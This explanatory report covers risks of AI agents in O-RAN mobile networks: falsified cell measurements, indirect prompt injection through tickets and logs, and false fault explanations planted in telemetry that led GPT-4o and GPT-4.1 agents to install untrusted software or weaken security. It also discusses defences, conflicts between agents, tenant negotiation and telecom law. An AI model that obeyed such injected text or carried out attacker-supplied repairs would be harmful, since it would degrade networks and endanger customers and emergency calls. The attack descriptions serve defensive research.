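Most experiments with falsified measurements in O-RAN concern older kinds of machine learning, not language models. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues tested an xApp that predicts the service quality a phone would get from each nearby cell and moves phones accordingly. They connected a simulated radio network to O-RAN's open-source controller software. The attacker ran one cell in a network shared by several companies and falsified only that cell's reports, using a copy of the prediction model.

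The cell received 248.5% more phones with falsified measurements than with accurate ones, or about three and a half times as many. Aizikovich and colleagues suggest a financial motive, since companies that share a network may earn money for each phone they serve.

Their defence learns how each cell's reports normally relate to those of the other cells, and flags reports that don't fit. It classified 99.2% of reports correctly and had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.978. If TP is the share of all reports that the detector correctly flagged, then

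0.978 = 2TP / (2TP + 0.008)

which gives a TP of about 0.18. So roughly 18% of the reports in the test were malicious, far more than an operator would expect in practice. If half of the detector's errors were false alarms, it would flag about 0.5% of honest reports. In a network of 1,000 cells that each report once a minute, engineers would get about five false alarms a minute.

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked two applications. The first, an xApp that identifies radio interference, ran on a 4G and 5G testbed with real radio transmissions. The second, an rApp that saves power, was tested with an emulator. The attacker could observe each application's inputs and decisions and alter the inputs, but could not access the model inside.

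Small changes to the data caused both applications to make wrong decisions that degraded the network. The attacks worked about as well as earlier ones that assumed full knowledge of the model. They could also succeed against two standard defences: adversarial training, which trains a model on manipulated examples, and distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs to make it less sensitive to small changes. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) had tested distillation against a malicious xApp the year before.

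Falsified data does more harm in some tasks than in others. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) analysed several uses of the near-real-time controller and found that falsified data could severely degrade traffic steering and energy saving. These are among the first tasks operators want to give agents.

The tiny, calculated changes in these experiments may not affect a language model, because they exploit the mathematics of a particular model. But an attacker can report a load of 10% instead of 70% without any such calculation, and a language model is no better able than other software to know the true figure unless it checks another source.

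### Text that a model obeys

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it can mistake part of a ticket for an order. An attack that exploits this is called indirect prompt injection. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks using tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages from network operations. The attacker could write text for the agent to read but could not change the operator's official approval records. The cruder attacks told the agent to ignore policy, while the others falsely claimed that a manager, a supplier or an emergency procedure had authorised a change.

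The experiment ran 80 attack scenarios on each of three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tools were imitations, so no real network was at risk.

| Defence | Attacks that led to an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% |
| A second check by the same model | 10.0% |
| A ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% |
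| A check of the official approval record | 0% |

The effectiveness of the defences in the prompt depended heavily on the model. With safety instructions, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 3.75% of attacks and Qwen2.5-7B in 63.75%. An operator could therefore lose most of its protection just by switching to another small model. The ban on configuration changes also blocked every legitimate change, while the check of approval records allowed all legitimate changes.

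That check is ordinary code that compares the proposed tool, device and settings with an approved change request and confirms that the maintenance window is open. The last row shows zero by design, because none of the attacks had a valid approval. The check would not help if false data had persuaded an engineer to approve the change. It also needs a record for each change, which an operator at Level 4 would not have for changes that agents make within policy. The operator would have to check those changes against another source that outsiders can't edit, such as a fixed list of the cells and settings each agent may change.

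### Text that a model believes

An attacker can manipulate an agent without giving it an order. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied agents that diagnose and repair cloud software. They tested the agents on a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service, not on phone networks. The attacker had no password, knew nothing about the agent, and could use only each service's public interface.

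When a request fails, software often records part of what the visitor submitted. Pasquini and colleagues tested an attack that uses this to place a false explanation of a fault in the telemetry, along with a harmful repair that seems to follow from it. The repairs were to install software from an untrusted source, return to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. In 180 trials with two kinds of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents proposed or carried out the attacker's repair 90% of the time on average.

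Ten ordinary injected commands, each tried three times in place of the false explanations, failed every time. In more than half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. The models had apparently learned to reject commands in their data, but not plausible accounts of what was wrong. Software that detects injected commands had the same weakness. Two of the three products tested caught none of the false explanations, and the third caught 15%.

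The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In some runs, they looked up the exact version of the software in use, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the repair might take this correct detail as a sign that the agent had checked its work.

GPT-4.1 was somewhat more resistant than GPT-4o, but even with GPT-4.1, the more careful of the two agents accepted the false repair 82% of the time. Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of late 2026. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies instructions hidden in security logs, but tests only GPT-4o mini, and without tools.

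The closest evidence on newer models comes from data analysis. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gave agents false results from their own tools. With GPT models, three kinds of agent completed 92% to 99% of tasks when the results were correct and 59% to 67% when they were false. In the harder of two groups of tasks, one type of agent completed every task with either model when the results were correct. When they were false, it completed 32% with GPT-5.4-mini and 68% with the better model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

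### What each defence can check

According to Gajjar and colleagues, O-RAN already requires xApps and rApps to have digital certificates to connect to their controllers, and the platform checks an app's files for tampering before installation. This stops a stranger from posing as a trusted app. But a certificate proves only where data came from, so a company that falsifies its own cell's load can still send the false figure with a valid certificate over an encrypted link.

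The check at installation has a similar limit, because harmful code can stay inactive until afterward. Gajjar and colleagues point out that most controllers don't monitor how a running app behaves. An operator can still limit the damage by giving an app read-only access to telemetry.

A detector's location in the network also affects which falsified measurements it can catch. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes an xApp that looks for falsified measurement reports. The paper assumes that the controller is trustworthy and that an attacker changes the data before it arrives there. A malicious xApp would change the data inside the controller, possibly after the detector has checked it.

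Comparing independent measurements can expose a false report even if it has a valid certificate. For example, all the traffic from a site's cells has to pass through the router that connects the site to the rest of the network. If cell i reports traffic xᵢ, the router measures y, and τ is the difference that the operator tolerates, then software can block the change when

|y − Σxᵢ| > τ

If three cells each report 5 Mbps and the router that serves them carries 180 Mbps, at least one of the figures is wrong. A check that compares these figures must allow for ordinary differences in timing and in how each device counts traffic, so it can miss a small falsification. It also fails if the attacker controls both sources, or if both figures come from the same counter and appear on different dashboards.

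Pasquini and colleagues' own defence finds the telemetry fields that outsiders can influence and replaces their contents with neutral labels before the agent sees them. This blocked every attack in their tests. In a separate test without attacks, the agent solved 17 of 36 problems with the defence and 18 without it. The method depends on finding every such field in advance, and it doesn't protect against a malicious tool or a compromised software supplier.

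Tickets are harder to clean because the customer's words are the evidence. When Tseng and colleagues removed addresses and device names from already uncertain tickets in FaulT-Bench, the share of answers that reported a nonexistent fault rose from 35% to 47%. An operator could have software extract details such as the location, device and time into fixed fields, and withhold the rest of the ticket from any agent that can make changes.

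When sources disagree, conventional software can restrict the agent to the safer action. If the cells and the router report very different loads, the software could let the agent turn carriers on but not off. This wastes some electricity but keeps customers connected. However, an attacker who can't cause a harmful change could still make the data disagree and stop the agent from saving energy. Some decisions have no safe option. If a base station seems to be sending malicious traffic, isolating it cuts off its customers, and leaving it connected may expose the rest of the network.

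### How realistic is the attacker's access?

Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker with the least access, since anyone can use a public website. A base station's logs contain much less text from the public than a web server's do, so the attack's 90% success rate may not apply to radio equipment. A phone company's support systems are more like the systems they tested, because customers write to them every day.

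Control of a cell is harder to get, but an operator could have it through a network-sharing agreement. Aizikovich and colleagues cite such agreements between Vodafone and Orange in Spain and between Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica in Germany. A partner would risk its contract and reputation by attacking, so an intruder in its systems may be the more likely attacker.

*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) argues that a malicious xApp is a cheaper means of attack than a fake base station or a jammer. It also cites a finding by O-RAN's security group that the controller's databases lacked authentication or authorisation. O-RAN now requires the controller to authenticate an xApp before giving it access to the shared data. An attacker would still have to get the malicious xApp past the operator's purchasing and installation checks, or compromise one already installed.

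Intrusions into phone companies show that determined attackers can get much deeper access. In late 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom they link to the Chinese government, had broken into several American telecom companies. The hackers stole call records and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Cisco's security researchers reported in February 2025 that the group had mostly used valid login details and in one case had kept its access for more than three years. It had also changed settings on network devices and erased logs to hide its activity.

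The published accounts describe espionage and do not report that Salt Typhoon manipulated an AI agent or falsified measurements to mislead automation. They also concern routers and other network equipment, not O-RAN controllers. But they suggest that an attacker could realistically have long-term access to telemetry, as laboratory studies assume. The erased logs are especially relevant because an agent investigating a fault would read the same logs and find nothing unusual.

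Gajjar and colleagues mention two other breaches, in which attackers took data from telecom companies. An intrusion at the Japanese company NTT Com exposed information about nearly 18,000 organisations, and malware at South Korea's SK Telecom leaked 26.96 million user records. Neither breach shows that the attackers could have falsified measurements, because reading data does not require permission to change it.

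An intruder who controls a router could cut off customers directly, but might deceive an agent to reach equipment that the intruder does not control. False traffic figures from one router might lead an agent to reconfigure base stations across a city, using the agent's valid credentials. The change log would show an authorised agent following its policy, perhaps with an engineer's approval. To discover what happened, investigators would need a copy of the original measurements that neither the agent nor the intruder could alter, and a second source to compare it with.

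## Conflicts between agents and between tenants

Agents can jointly harm a network even when their data is accurate and each does its own job correctly. If one agent saves power and another protects download speeds, customers can end up with worse service than either agent would have provided alone. These conflicts are harder to resolve when the agents belong to different companies that want different things from the same base station.

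### Three types of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict between applications on its controllers, as Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues explain in *PACIFISTA* (2024):

- In a direct conflict, two applications control the same setting. For example, two xApps might both set the number of resource blocks for a video slice, one to raise its speed and the other to save power.
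- In an indirect conflict, the applications control different settings, but engineers can observe that those settings affect each other or the same measurement. An application that tilts an antenna and one that adjusts when phones hand over can both move the border between two cells.
- In an implicit conflict, the settings also affect each other, but nobody can observe the connection.

*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an implicit conflict between two xApps on a test cell. One xApp limited a device's download speed to about 2 Mbps and renewed its setting every three seconds. The other was supposed to limit how densely the cell packed data into its signal. According to the software catalogue, the two had no settings or measurements in common. But both wrote to the same control object in the base station,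 so each renewal of the speed limit erased the second xApp's setting. The second xApp worked properly when it ran alone.

The developer of an xApp declares which settings it controls, so an operator can find direct conflicts by comparing these lists. This is harder with a language model agent that has a general configuration tool, because the agent could change almost any setting. Its list would overlap with every other application's, and the operator would learn little about which conflicts are likely.

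### Two agents and one carrier

Suppose a cell has two equal carriers, each 25% full. An energy agent switches one off whenever the load is below 30%. Its traffic moves to the other carrier, which is then 50% full. A quality agent switches the idle carrier back on whenever the load is above 45%, so both return to 25% and the energy agent switches one off again. If the agents alternate, with one acting each minute, the carrier changes state 60 times an hour. Each agent's log shows only successful actions, but phones keep moving between carriers and little energy is saved.

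The thresholds look safely apart, but switching off a carrier doubles the load on the other. Let L be the load on each carrier when both are on, s the threshold for switching one off and r the threshold for switching it back on. The loop occurs when

r/2 < L < s

With these thresholds, that means any load between 22.5% and 30%. The range disappears if r is at least 2s, so the operator could raise the upper threshold to 60% or cut the lower one to 22.5%. Traffic also fluctuates, so a wider gap is safer. With thresholds of 20% and 60%, the remaining carrier is less than 40% full after the shutdown, and traffic would have to grow by more than half before the quality agent intervened. However, a wider gap gives the energy agent fewer chances to save power.

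A delay can also slow the loop. If the energy agent has to wait 30 minutes after each reopening, the carrier changes state about four times an hour instead of 60. To stop the loop completely, the delay has to last until traffic leaves the range. For example, once the quality agent has reopened a carrier, the energy agent could leave it on for the rest of the night.

Ranking the agents would not stop this loop. A1gent's action merger, for instance, ranks competing proposals, but the energy agent makes its proposal at 25% load and the quality agent makes its own at 50%, so the merger would receive one reasonable proposal at a time. A1gent's waiting times would help more.

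### Measuring a conflict before deployment

PACIFISTA is a system for estimating how badly two applications would conflict before an operator runs them together. Brach del Prever and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Deutsche Telekom, designed it to work in four steps:

1. It runs each application in a test environment under set conditions, such as a given number of phones and amount of traffic, and records the settings the application chooses and the resulting performance.
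2. It draws a graph that links applications to the settings they control, and settings to the measurements they affect. If two applications lead to the same setting or measurement, they may conflict.
3. It compares the records of each pair and calculates a severity score between 0 and 1.
4. It deploys applications in order of priority and leaves out any whose score with one already chosen is above the operator's tolerance.

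The comparison uses cumulative distributions. For each value x, F(x) is the share of the time that a setting or measurement was at or below x. One way to compare two applications is to take the largest gap between their curves:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

This detects a difference but doesn't measure its size well, because D is close to 1 whenever the two applications rarely choose the same values. PACIFISTA therefore also calculates a distance from the area between the curves. In one test, two pairs of xApps had similar D values, 0.98 and 1.00, but their area-based distances were 0.49 and 0.81.

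The tests ran on a radio network emulator with one base station, six phones and 50 resource blocks. None of the xApps was a language model, and five of them drew allocations at random around different averages. An xApp that favoured speed gave the video slice a median of about 4 Mbps when it ran alone. When an energy-saving xApp ran at the same time, the allocation swung back and forth and the median speed fell by about half. The network also used more resource blocks than the energy-saving xApp would have used alone, so neither xApp achieved its goal. In a separate comparison of the same pair, the speed fell by 32%. Even when two xApps behaved similarly, the slice lost 16% of its speed.

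A tolerance of 0.25 would have allowed the milder pair, which scored 0.21, and blocked the other, which scored 0.59. The score does not directly predict how much speed is lost, and Brach del Prever and colleagues leave that prediction to future work. The effect also depends on whose service the operator measures. In the milder case, the xApp that slowed the video slice gave a low-latency slice 51% more resource blocks and shortened its queue by 84%.

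Language model agents would be harder to profile, because their behaviour also depends on the instructions they receive. The operator would have to repeat the tests after each model update, as with trial periods.

### Language models that plan around conflicts

Researchers at the University of Bristol tested three GPT-5 agents that worked in sequence to choose combinations of xApps that wouldn't conflict (Li, Wu and Simeonidou, *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN*, March 2026). The first agent listed possible conflicts, the second chose xApps for each intent, and the third corrected the plan. The test used 14 xApps and seven intents, such as saving energy at night or keeping delays in a factory below 5 milliseconds.

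The team of agents found the right plan within six attempts in all four simulated scenarios. A first-come, first-served rule did poorly because it skipped any plan that conflicted with one already in place and never reconsidered the earlier choice. A single GPT-5 agent also solved every scenario, but it needed 49 attempts in the simplest one, where the team needed two. In the hardest scenario it needed only 10, while the team needed five, so chance may explain part of the difference.

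The researchers had written the correct answer to each scenario in advance, and the agents kept trying until they matched it. An operator has no such answers to check against, so it would have to carry out a plan and measure the results, as the same group did in its October study.

That study simulated 300 mobile devices, 17 xApps and 19 intents in 10 cases. It added two types of conflict to O-RAN's list. In a policy conflict, one xApp has to serve two policies but cannot satisfy both. In an objective conflict, no choice of xApps can meet both goals. A reasoning agent decided which new intents to accept while keeping existing ones within their targets. The software then ran the plan and measured the results for 120 seconds. If a target was missed, a diagnosis agent looked for the cause and the reasoning agent tried again, up to 10 attempts in total.

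On average, the system using OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B met all targets in nine of the 10 cases and accepted 15.4 of the 29 new requests, six of which were impossible by design. Li and colleagues report that this is over 15 times as many as the best earlier methods, including a version of PACIFISTA, but those methods accepted at most one request. They also had only one attempt and could not learn from the measurements, so the comparison shows the value of retrying as much as the value of language models.

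The simulation does not capture the harm that retries could do to customers. The system averaged 2.16 attempts per case, and in a live network each failed attempt could give customers two minutes of poor service. The choice of model also affected the results. In one case with four existing and four new intents, GPT-OSS met every target in all five runs, while Qwen 72B did so in only one.

In another test, on a real radio cell with two devices, the speed limit kept erasing the other xApp's setting. The diagnosis agent correctly identified the cause. The reasoning agent tried a different xApp, which had the same problem, and then rejected the request. The rejection protected the existing service, but a programmer would have to change how the xApps write their settings before both could run together.

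### When the agents have different owners

In all these experiments, one operator owned the network and could decide which goal mattered most. Priorities are harder to set among tenants, which are customers, operators or workloads that share network equipment, because each tenant's agent has no reason to protect the others' service.

Network slices are the most familiar case of conflict between tenants. An operator may sell guarantees to a broadcaster and a factory on the assumption that they will rarely need full capacity at the same time. Capacity also varies, because a resource block carries less data to a phone with a weak signal. A slice can therefore need many more blocks to keep the same speed, even if its customers have not increased their use.

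Operators that share base stations can divide resource blocks, but an antenna has only one tilt at a time and a shared carrier is either on or off. If one operator's agent switches off a shared carrier because its own customers are asleep, it may cut capacity for the other operator's customers who work at night. Because the operators compete, neither may want to show the other where its customers are or how much they use the network.

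In the AI-and-RAN plans described earlier, AI computing can compete with the radio network for processors. A base station has to process each burst of radio data within a fraction of a millisecond to a few milliseconds. If an AI job slows the processor and the radio software misses its deadline, the data is lost or has to be sent again. Suppose a sales agent rents out processors that look idle at midnight, while an energy agent moves the radio software onto fewer processors. Each choice is safe alone, but together they leave no room for a sudden rise in calls. Giving the radio software priority is sensible here because many AI jobs can pause, although the AI customer bears the delay. The operator still has to keep some processors free because pausing a job takes time.

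### Dividing 100 resource blocks

Suppose a cell has 100 resource blocks. Tenant A's agent asks for 60 and tenant B's asks for 50, so the cell is 10 blocks short.

| Method | A gets | B gets | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority for A | 60 | 40 | B, whenever the cell is full |
| Shares in proportion to requests | About 55 | About 45 | Both, but an honest tenant loses more if the other exaggerates |
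| Auction in which B bids more for the last blocks | 50 | 50 | A, and more generally tenants with less money |
| Negotiation in which A agrees to postpone a download | 50 now, more later | 50 | A has to wait; a tenant with a weak agent may get a poor deal |

Fixed priority is quick and predictable, so it suits services that cannot tolerate delay. But B's service could stay poor for hours while A uses its last 10 blocks for something unimportant.

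Proportional shares spread the loss but reward exaggeration. If B asks for 90 blocks instead of the 50 it needs, the requests add up to 150. A then gets 60/150 of the cell's 100 blocks, or 40, which is 20 short of its need, while B gets 60, which is 10 more than it needs. A's agent will soon learn to exaggerate as well. If both ask for 100, each gets 50, and the operator can no longer infer need from the requests.

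The operator could instead base the shares on what each tenant has paid for, and lend out any blocks that a tenant isn't using. It could also charge for blocks that a tenant reserves but leaves idle. A tenant could get around either rule by sending meaningless traffic to make its reservation look necessary.

In an auction, exaggeration costs money. Suppose A would pay €1 for each of the 10 contested blocks and B would pay €2. B wins them and, under the Vickrey auction rule, pays what A would have paid, €10 in total. If the tenants don't collude, neither gains by misstating what the blocks are worth to it. But willingness to pay is a poor measure of public importance, since a streaming company could outbid a clinic. An operator that earns more when capacity is scarce also has less reason to add any.

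Negotiation can find solutions that the other methods miss, because tenants can trade time, delay and price as well as blocks. Language models also seem better suited to negotiation than to the other methods, since owners can explain their priorities to them in ordinary words.

### Agents that negotiate for tenants

Researchers at EURECOM, a French research institute, have built several systems of this kind. *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed one, in which each tenant has a language model agent and the network has a mediator agent. Conventional software calculates three possible deals that respect the cell's limits and each tenant's minimum requirements. The tenants' agents state which deal they prefer and why, the mediator recommends one, and the discussion continues until all agree. The slow controller then turns the agreement into a policy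 for the fast controller.

The test used a real 5G cell with three devices, one for each slice. An airport lounge wanted fast video, a factory wanted short delays for its robots, and a sensor company wanted low costs. The agents agreed on a deal in one round in every phase of the test. These were the three deals in the opening phase:

| Deal | Video | Factory | Sensors | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
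| 1 | 60.72 Mbps | 34.82 Mbps | 38.14 Mbps | 26.16 W |
| 2 (chosen) | 60.02 Mbps | 35.40 Mbps | 38.26 Mbps | 22.84 W |
| 3 | 60.06 Mbps | 35.52 Mbps | 38.11 Mbps | 28.22 W |

No tenant's speed differed by more than 0.7 Mbps between the deals, so quick agreement is not surprising. The conventional software had already made the important allocation choices. A harder test would include a deal that one tenant badly wanted and another could not accept.

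When the signal became much weaker, the total agreed speed fell from about 134 Mbps to 25 Mbps. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues report that the deals met every tenant's requirements in every phase. But the tenants had restated those requirements at the start of each phase, and the video tenant had lowered its minimum from 60 to 10 Mbps. A real customer with a contract for 60 Mbps might refuse to accept less.

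The paper's summary reports a 37% rise in throughput, while its results section reports up to 66%. The higher figure is the factory's increase from 35 to 58 Mbps after it swapped roles with the video tenant, whose speed fell from 60 to 38 Mbps. This is still useful because the capacity went to the tenant that wanted it at the time, but total throughput barely changed.

The group's other work supports leaving the calculations to conventional software. Chatzistefandinis's doctoral thesis, *Agentic AI for 6G radio access network automation*, reports that combining language models with such software produced one-fifth as many decision errors as using language models alone. The system behind that result, *Symbiotic Agents* (2025), also ran on a single cell with one controller. These tests cannot show how negotiation would work among hundreds of tenants across a city, where a deal in one cell affects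 interference in the next.

To discourage bad behaviour, Agoran also uses a separate language model to look for manipulative messages, and it can warn an agent or fine it by reducing its influence. In a test with agents that were hostile or merely disagreeable, the detector missed 40 of 270 hostile messages and wrongly flagged 12 of 180 disagreeable ones. A tenant that argues hard for a legitimate need could therefore lose influence. The detector may also miss an agent that politely asks for 60 blocks when it needs 40. To catch this, the operator has to compare the tenant's requests with its actual use.

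### Would a central arbiter solve the problem?

The NGMN Alliance would let agents settle minor conflicts between themselves, send risky or cross-domain ones to a supervising agent, and bring in engineers when necessary. A supervising agent could easily stop the carrier loop because it would have both agents' actions in one log. It could also detect that forty small power reductions add up to a gap in coverage.

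An arbiter between agents needs a common picture of the network, which NGMN lists among the industry's gaps. Agents can disagree even when they read the same counter. If the energy agent averages a carrier's load over an hour and the quality agent averages it over a minute, one may correctly report 25% and the other 50% during a short peak. The arbiter has to know that the two figures are averaged over different periods. In a shared network, it may also need data that competing operators don't want to disclose.

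The arbiter's job has to stay fairly small. Brach del Prever and colleagues argue that a single controller for a whole network is impractical because it would have to consider too many combinations of settings and conditions in real time. An arbiter that only settles disputes has less to consider, but it still has to predict the effects of each choice. The Bristol experiments suggest how much those predictions depend on the model.

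An arbiter can also fail. If it stops responding, the other agents need a safe default, such as keeping the last agreed settings within fixed limits. If they all go back to acting independently, loops that the arbiter had been suppressing could start in many cells at once. A faulty arbiter that keeps responding may be worse, because it has authority over every other agent and can repeat the same bad decision across the network. Fixed limits enforced by conventional software would have to apply to the arbiter too.

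Finally, the mediator may favour the network's owner. In Agoran, the owner writes the mediator's goal. In the test, that goal was to balance the tenants' interests but put low energy use first, and the agents chose the deal that used the least energy. Agoran also lowers an agent's trust score when the agent disagrees with the mediator. The reduction is at most 5% of the full score, but it penalises a tenant for resisting the owner's preference even when the tenant is right.

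This matters most when the owner competes with the tenants, as when rival operators share a base station. An arbiter could give the owner's customers slightly more capacity in each busy period and still explain every decision convincingly. To guard against this, the operators could write the sharing rule into their contract, run it in code that both can inspect, and let an outside auditor replay past decisions. A language model could still help find a compromise, but it would have no power to change the rule.

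### Emergency traffic

Emergency traffic should come first in all of these schemes. Suppose an ambulance at an accident near the cell with 100 resource blocks needs 30 of them for video, which leaves 70 for the two tenants. With proportional shares, A gets about 38 and B about 32. With fixed priority, A keeps its 60 and B falls from 40 to 10, so B loses all 30 blocks that the ambulance uses. The operator should decide before an accident whether that is acceptable.

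An operator can reserve blocks for emergencies, but an agent that tries to use every block efficiently may release them because they could sit unused for weeks. The minimum reserve should therefore be a hard limit that no agent can edit. Tenants can still borrow the idle blocks if the base station's scheduler can take them back at once. Agents are too slow to reclaim them, since the fastest model in the Agoran tests needed 1.3 seconds to complete a negotiation.

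Priority also has to be assigned by call instead of by tenant, because someone using the video company's slice may need to call an ambulance. The core network can recognise a call to an emergency number and mark it for the scheduler. If tenants' agents could apply that mark themselves, they would have a strong incentive to mark ordinary traffic as emergency calls. The Bristol and EURECOM tests did not include emergency calls, so they provide no evidence of how their agents would treat one when every tenant is asking for more capacity.

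## What regulators require of operators

An operator that fails to connect emergency calls has broadly the same legal duties whether an engineer, a script or a language model agent caused the failure. Most of these duties come from telecom law. AI laws add little for now, because the strictest of them does not yet apply to infrastructure and may never cover most network agents.

The rules also differ in how binding they are. A regulator can fine an operator for breaking a statute or regulation. A code of practice describes the government's preferred way to comply, and an operator that chooses another method may have to explain why. There is no penalty for ignoring voluntary guidance, though a court may consult it when deciding what a careful operator would have done.

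### European Union: a warning within 24 hours

The EU's main telecom security law is NIS2, a directive that each member state turns into national law. It covers accidents as well as attacks, because it defines an incident as any event that compromises a service's availability or integrity. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against all kinds of hazard (EUR-Lex, 2022). These include backups, disaster recovery, access control, secure maintenance and checks on suppliers. An operator that gives a supplier's agent access to its routers therefore has to consider how securely that supplier develops its software.

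Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and take training, and they can be held liable if the company breaks the rules. For the largest operators, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

After a significant incident, the operator has three deadlines:

- It sends an early warning to the national cybersecurity response team or regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident.
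- It sends a fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact, within 72 hours of becoming aware.
- It sends a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

An incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption, or considerable damage to other people. An agent's faulty change could therefore be reportable even if software rolled it back within minutes. Reporting an incident does not in itself increase the operator's liability.

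The EU may simplify incident reporting by creating a single channel for reports while keeping the existing deadlines, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Member states were still negotiating the digital omnibus package in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

A separate law, the European Electronic Communications Code, requires voice service providers to take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted, even in a catastrophic network failure.

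### United Kingdom: a statute, regulations and a code

British telecom security law consists of a general statute, more specific regulations and a detailed code. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added security duties to an older communications law. The Act covers anything that compromises a network's availability or performance, so an accidental outage can count as a "security compromise". Regulations made in 2022 list specific measures operators must take. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaching these duties.

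One of the regulations requires operators to take appropriate measures so that they can, if necessary, run their networks without people, equipment or stored data outside the UK. An operator whose agent depends on a model in a foreign data centre therefore needs another way to do the agent's work. The code expects operators to be able to maintain mobile calls, text messages and domestic data connections for a month after losing international links.

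The UK's Telecommunications Security Code of Practice dates from 2022, and the government laid a revised version before Parliament in June 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Telecoms* (2026) advised operators to expect the revision to take effect around mid-July unless either House objected. The code applies to operators with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026) states that the revision doesn't change the law.

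The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) adds guidance on automation that fits language model agents well, although it does not mention them. Under the draft, operators decide which activities are suitable for automation. They should consider whether the data comes from a trusted source, whether the outputs are as expected, and how easily staff could roll back a failed change or return to doing the work by hand. Each automated process must have a named business and operational owner.

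Operators can comply without following the code. But if Ofcom has reasonable grounds to suspect that an operator isn't following it, the operator has to explain why. Courts must also take the code into account where it is relevant.

On 25 June 2023, a fault disrupted BT's emergency call service for more than ten hours, and almost 14,000 attempts to call 999 failed. The fault began with a configuration error in a file on a server, and staff then had trouble switching to the backup system. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million under its emergency access rules because BT had inadequate warning systems and procedures. The same reasoning would apply if an agent had written the file.

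### United States: minutes for 911, hours for the FCC

The FCC's outage rules use a numerical threshold. Under the rules as they stood at the end of 2025, a mobile operator has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. With U users affected for t minutes, the test is

t ≥ 30 and U × t ≥ 900,000

An outage that affects 30,000 people reaches the threshold in 30 minutes, while one that affects 5,000 takes three hours. Separate tests apply to outages that affect airports, major military sites and 911 call centres.

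An operator must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, and send an initial report within three days and a final report within 30 days. If the outage could affect a 911 call centre, the operator must also alert the centre within 30 minutes of discovering the outage, so that the centre can publicise another number.

The FCC also has reliability rules for companies that deliver 911 calls directly to call centres. Each year these companies must certify that they have taken reasonable measures on backup power, separate circuits and network monitoring. A mobile operator that only passes calls to such a company doesn't have to certify this, but it must still transmit 911 calls from its network.

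Two settlements show how the FCC treats errors made during network changes. In December 2022, a Verizon employee reapplied a security file that the company already knew was faulty, and 911 calls failed in several southeastern states for nearly two hours. Verizon agreed to pay $1.05 million. In August 2023, a contractor's technician disabled part of AT&T's 911 network during a test that had not gone through the usual technical review, and more than 400 calls failed. AT&T agreed to pay $950,000. Both operators also had to adopt compliance plans, which may matter more to a large company than the payments.

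### Australia: tighter rules after Optus

Australia tightened its rules after two Optus outages. During the first, in November 2023, 2,145 people could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency call service. Operators must arrange welfare checks for people whose emergency calls fail in a significant outage. Optus later paid penalties of more than A$12 million, partly because it had failed to check on 369 of the 2,145 people.

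A government review of that outage made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. One was that base stations should stop transmitting when they lose their connection to the core network, so that phones look for another operator. This would help in an outage like the one at Rogers, but not in one like Optus's in 2025, when the base stations stayed connected and only emergency calls failed.

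Since 1 November 2025, operators have had to report emergency call outages to the regulator, ACMA, and to the emergency services in real time. A separate standard requires them to keep customers informed during major outages. Parliament also created a Triple Zero Custodian within the federal government, which can demand information from operators and oversee the whole emergency call system. Another law raised the general maximum penalty for breaking telecom rules from A$250,000 to about A$10 million.

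### When the EU AI Act would cover an agent

The EU's AI Act places its strictest operating requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that an operator uses as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, such as public phone networks. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this category. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

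The guidelines set two conditions. First, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to prevent or limit injury or property damage. A fire alarm system in a cloud data centre meets this condition, but AI that optimises a network, manages trouble tickets or predicts network load does not. Second, a member state must have formally identified the operator as a critical entity. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company but not at another.

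Under this interpretation, a radio-tuning agent would almost certainly fall outside the category, because its purpose is to improve service. A fault-repair agent probably would too, because it does not protect equipment or buildings from physical harm, even though it may restore calls that save lives. An agent that controls cooling or fire suppression in an operator's data centre could qualify.

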